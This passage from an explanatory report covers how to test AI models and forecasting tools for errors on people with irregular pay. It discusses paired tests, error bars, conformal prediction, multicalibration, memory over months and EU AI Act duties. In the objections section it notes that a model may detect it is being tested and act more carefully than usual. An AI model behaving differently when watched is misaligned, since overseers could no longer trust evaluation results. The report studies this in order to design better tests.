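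*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "misalignment" more narrowly, for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, for reasons internal to the system. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral because nobody has told it about the funeral, that is a mistake. By this standard, a chatbot that has only last month's pay also makes a mistake when it recommends too high a rent, even though it could have asked for more information. It could more plausibly be called misaligned if it has all twelve payslips and uses only one. Testers should therefore separate cases with a full history from cases where the history is missing. In the second group, they can score only whether the model asks for the facts or states its assumption.

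A model's default behavior can differ greatly from what it can do on request. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models produced an unusual kind of solution that doesn't work through cause and effect in 80 to 87 percent of direct requests, but in none of 300 ordinary runs. This wasn't a fault, since nobody would want such solutions by default, but it shows that success on request can reveal very little about what a model does unasked.

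A model can also worry too much about uneven pay and warn the clerk about slack months she will never have. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model tendencies that can be either too weak or too strong:

chance of success = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and l and u are the lowest and highest levels that suit the case. The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a controls how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. If θ is the tendency to plan for uneven pay, the stagehand's case needs a high level and the clerk's a low one. Where the two ranges don't overlap, no fixed level suits both people, so the model has to adapt to the history. In experiments with six families of models, tendencies measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others.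 A model that assumes steady pay in rent questions may therefore do the same in budgets.

### How big is the gap?

Suppose a model answers 400 pairs, each with a steady and an irregular version.

| | Irregular version right | Irregular version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steady version right | 280 | 60 |
| Steady version wrong | 20 | 40 |

The model is right in 85 percent of steady versions and 75 percent of irregular ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Only the 80 pairs with different results affect the gap, which is (60 − 20) ÷ 400.

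To find the margin of error, testers score each pair 1 if only the irregular version fails, −1 if only the steady version fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.10, and its standard error is the square root of the variance divided by the number of pairs:

variance = 80/400 − 0.10² = 0.19

standard error = √(0.19 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0218

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 5.7 to 14.3 points. If the testers had used 400 steady cases and 400 unrelated irregular ones, the same accuracy figures would have given a wider interval, from 4.5 to 15.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever practical.

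This interval assumes that the pairs are independent. But testers might write 40 scenarios and make ten pairs from each by changing the amounts, and a model that misreads one scenario will often fail all ten. If the correlation between scores within a scenario is 0.3, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the interval widens to between 1.8 and 18.2. Adding new scenarios would therefore improve the test much more than adding new amounts to existing ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cautions that some groups of questions are much more repetitive than others, so a single correlation for all of them is only an approximation.

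Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, warns that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Testers should ask each question several times and average its answers within the pair, without counting the repeats as extra pairs.

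Suppose the reminder about pay reduces the gap from 10 points to 2. The 8 points it removed then came from the model's default assumption, and testers can calculate an interval for them in the same way, from the change in each pair's score. If the gap stays at 10 points, the model probably lacks the ability.

The overall figure can still be misleading. If half of the 400 pairs are directional and account for the whole gap, the gap is 20 points among those pairs and zero among the rest.

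### Ranges that are right on average

Averages can hide failure in forecasts too. Suppose a lender's model gives a range for each person's pay next month, and 90 percent of people's actual pay falls within their range. The ranges cover 98 percent of outcomes for the steady 80 percent of people but only 58 percent for everyone else:

0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90

Among 1,000 people, pay falls outside the range for 16 of the 800 with steady pay and 84 of the 200 with irregular pay. People with irregular pay make up a fifth of the group but account for 84 percent of the misses.

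This can happen when a model gives everyone a range of the same width. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 for steady workers and 577 for irregular ones, a range of 465 either side of the forecast produces these figures. To cover 90 percent of outcomes in both groups, the model would need a range of about 329 either side for steady workers and 949 for irregular ones. The wider range doesn't make the forecast more accurate, but it shows the lender how uncertain the forecast is.

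Conformal prediction is a common way to set such ranges. A developer measures how far past forecasts missed and picks a width that would have covered 90 percent of the outcomes. If past and future cases are interchangeable, the basic method guarantees 90 percent coverage on average, which still allows the split between 98 and 58 percent. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the guarantee to groups that the developer chooses in advance, such as people whose pay had a coefficient of variation above 0.4 over the past year.

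### What multicalibration guarantees

Multicalibration does something similar for risk scores. A score is calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 percent have the outcome. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, note that a score can be calibrated for a whole group and still treat some of its members badly, because a lazy developer can give everyone in the group the average risk. They therefore require calibration, within a small margin, for every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, so one might be renters and another people who changed jobs twice this year. In outline, the method works like this:

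1. Start with any set of predictions.
2. Look for a group, and a level of predicted risk within it, where the average prediction differs from the actual rate by more than the margin.
3. Move those people's predictions towards the actual rate.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

This correction need not make the predictions less accurate overall. But the guarantee covers only groups that are above a minimum size and that a program can identify from the data. If a lender's file holds only one month's pay, no program can identify people with uneven pay, so the guarantee doesn't protect them as a group. Covering smaller groups also takes far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest upper bound on the number of examples needed grows 64-fold when the minimum group size is halved, though they also give a better bound.

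The guarantee doesn't cover any one person's outcome. The researchers give the example of a forecast, made a year ahead, that each of ten winter days in a city has an 80 percent chance of rain. If it rains on eight of them, the forecast was perfectly calibrated, but it didn't identify the two dry days. Similarly, a multicalibrated score can give the right average risk for hourly workers with low savings without showing which of them will lose their shifts.

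### What adaptive conformal inference guarantees

Adaptive conformal inference deals with patterns that change over time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the ranges after every forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate α might be 10 percent, and αₜ is the rate the method currently uses to set the range. The term errₜ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its range and 0 otherwise. With that target and the researchers' step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

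Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share price volatility. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, ranges with a fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to their target.

The method needs no assumption about how the data change. After T forecasts, the difference between the actual and target miss rates is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (Tγ)

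where α₁ is the starting value. With a starting value of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, this comes to 181 ÷ T. A lender that updates one shared setting after each of 100,000 forecasts gets a limit below 0.2 percentage points, but all the misses could still fall on borrowers with uneven pay.

If the lender gave each borrower a separate setting, the guarantee would be almost useless. The miss rate can't differ from a 10 percent target by more than 90 percentage points, and the guaranteed limit of 181 ÷ T stays above that until a borrower has nearly 17 years of monthly forecasts. A step of 0.1 would lower the limit to 10 ÷ T, or about 8 percentage points after ten years. But a single miss would then cut αₜ from 10 percent to 1 percent, so the ranges would swing between narrow and very wide.

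Even if a person's forecast ranges miss in exactly 10 percent of months, all of those misses could come when she loses work. Both methods leave irreducible error, so neither can guarantee an accurate forecast for one individual.

A fairness result from one period may also fail to hold in the next. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways this can happen. The mix of people can change, for example if more of them take gig work. The link between facts about a person and outcomes can also change, as when a new Medicaid rule makes working only 60 hours in a month a reason to lose coverage. Testers should therefore include histories more recent than the model's training data and repeat the test when rules change.

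### Conversations over several months

Paired questions test how a model reads a history it receives all at once, but a chatbot or a form-filling AI agent usually learns about changes one at a time. Unlike the memory test by Chao and colleagues, this part of the evaluation gives each user several changes, including a return to an earlier situation. The man with the warehouse job could be one of the users.

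| Month | What he mentions | What he asks for | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | He earns £1,600 a month at a warehouse and rents a flat | A budget | Uses both facts |
| March | His sister's sofa is hurting his back | Help with a form that needs his address | Asks where he is living |
| May | He spent the week handing out CVs | Whether he can keep his car | Asks whether he still has a wage |
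| August | He is back at the warehouse three days a week | A new budget | Asks what he earns now |

August is the hardest month for a simple memory system. If the system permanently deleted the warehouse job in May, it may fail to record his return. If it restores the January record, it will budget for January's £1,600. As in the paired tests, a control user goes through the same four conversations without moving or losing his job.

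Each measure needs to count two opposite errors, since otherwise a model can score well by always doing the same thing.

| Measure | One error | The opposite error |
|---|---|---|
| Stale facts | Puts the old flat on the form | Forgets something still true, such as his daughter's age |
| Clarifying questions | Writes the August budget without asking about pay | Asks for facts that couldn't change the answer |
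| Direction of error | Tells someone they qualify when they don't | Tells someone they don't qualify when they do |
| Referral to a person | Handles a disputed debt alone | Sends every simple question to an adviser |

*Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) shows why an evaluation needs to score both kinds of memory error. The paper tested ways of storing facts about a user directly in a model's weights. One existing method recalled 82 percent of facts that were still valid but never answered "unknown" after a fact had expired. In its most favourable setting, the paper's new method recalled 68 percent of valid facts and answered "unknown" for 59 percent of expired ones. The paper also found that the content of a fact is a weak guide to how long it will last. An address may stay valid for decades for one user and for a week for another, so the system has to learn from each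 user's history.

Testers should check whether a model can find a new fact and also how it uses that fact. Chao and colleagues tested one memory system, LightMem, with requests that assumed an outdated fact. It retrieved the newer information in about 78 percent of cases, but 99 percent of its answers in those cases were still wrong.

A clarifying question is useful if different replies would lead to different advice. The chatbot should ask for the man's new wage because it changes his budget, but it doesn't need his previous wage. Counting the questions the chatbot asks the control user shows whether it asks everyone the same questions.

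An average can hide errors in opposite directions. If a chatbot suggests a rent $360 too high for one person and $360 too low for another, its average error is zero. Errors in opposite directions can also do different amounts of harm. Someone who wrongly believes she qualifies for Medicaid wastes time on an application, while someone who wrongly believes she doesn't may go without insurance.

Referral matters most where the rules leave a decision to staff, as with averaging a carer's earnings. A good referral includes whom to contact, what to bring and the deadline. Testers can stop a form-filling agent before it submits the form and compare every field with the facts on that date. A human or a language model needs to judge open-ended answers. In Chao and colleagues' test, the model judge agreed with people in 95.8 percent of cases, but testers would need to repeat that check for benefits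 advice.

### Objections to the design

A model may do worse on irregular cases simply because the arithmetic is harder. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoided this problem by writing questions easy enough that ability would rarely be the obstacle. Testers can do the same and allow a calculator. They can also reuse the numbers in a neutral question, such as one about a shop's monthly deliveries. If the model answers correctly when the numbers are 3,200 and 800 boxes but not when they are amounts of pay, arithmetic isn't the cause. If it gets both wrong, users still get bad advice, but the remedy is better calculation.

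Irregularity also tends to go with poverty, so a gap in the model's performance might reflect low income. Using pairs with equal total income removes most of this problem. Testers can also repeat each pair with pay, bills and savings four times as high. If the model still does worse on a stagehand who earns 96,000, low income can't be the reason. The test measures the model's behaviour but not the total harm. Outside the test, people with uneven pay often have little saved, so the same bad advice hurts them more.

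An objection that is harder to dismiss is that synthetic histories may be unrealistic. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh used a language model to generate 909 histories, each covering 700 to 1,500 days. They argue that real histories are rarely suitable because privacy rules limit collection, important changes are sparse, and nobody knows exactly when each fact stopped being true. Testers could make invented pay more realistic by matching it to payroll data, including how much a drop in pay one month carries over to the next. They could also add a smaller set of real histories from volunteers, with answers from benefits advisers. Even then, the test would show that a model fails under certain conditions, but not how many users it fails. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe their questions as a stress test, not an estimate of what people ask.

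Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and respond more carefully than usual. Testers can reduce this risk by placing the questions among ordinary requests, writing them the way users do and keeping some of them unpublished. In half of the runs, they can also tell the model that it is being tested. If the gap shrinks in those runs, telling the model about the test changes its behaviour, and the gap in ordinary use may be larger than the measured one. If the gap stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests, because it may have detected the test in both halves.

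### What the EU AI Act would require

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of some systems to examine their data for problems like these. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists tools for managing workers as high-risk, along with certain uses in access to essential services, including credit scoring. A general chatbot probably doesn't become high-risk because someone asks it about rent.

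Article 10 of the Act covers the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must:

- state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to deal with them
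- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors
- take account of the behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

Under *Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a lender that uses last month's pay to represent a person's income would have to state that assumption. If it left out applicants with short or interrupted bank records, as the FinRegLab study did, it would have to consider whether the remaining data were representative enough. But the article doesn't mention income volatility or require paired tests, and a lender might argue that good overall accuracy is sufficient. Paired histories could still serve as testing data, which the article defines as data for independently confirming a system's expected performance before release.

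For high-risk systems that don't involve training a model, the duties apply only to the testing data. The Act won't cover many fixed rules at all, because it defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. Officials wrote out Robodebt's formula in full, so it probably doesn't meet that definition.

The duties on high-risk systems haven't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act on 8 July 2026, lists late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities among its reasons. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only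 one of the planned standards, on quality management.

The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Pay records and work schedules don't normally count as sensitive data, so a lender could compare its errors for steady and irregular earners under ordinary data protection law, without relying on this exception.

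Public authorities that use high-risk systems, and anyone who uses one to assess creditworthiness, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act. A benefits agency could ask the supplier for paired results at that stage.
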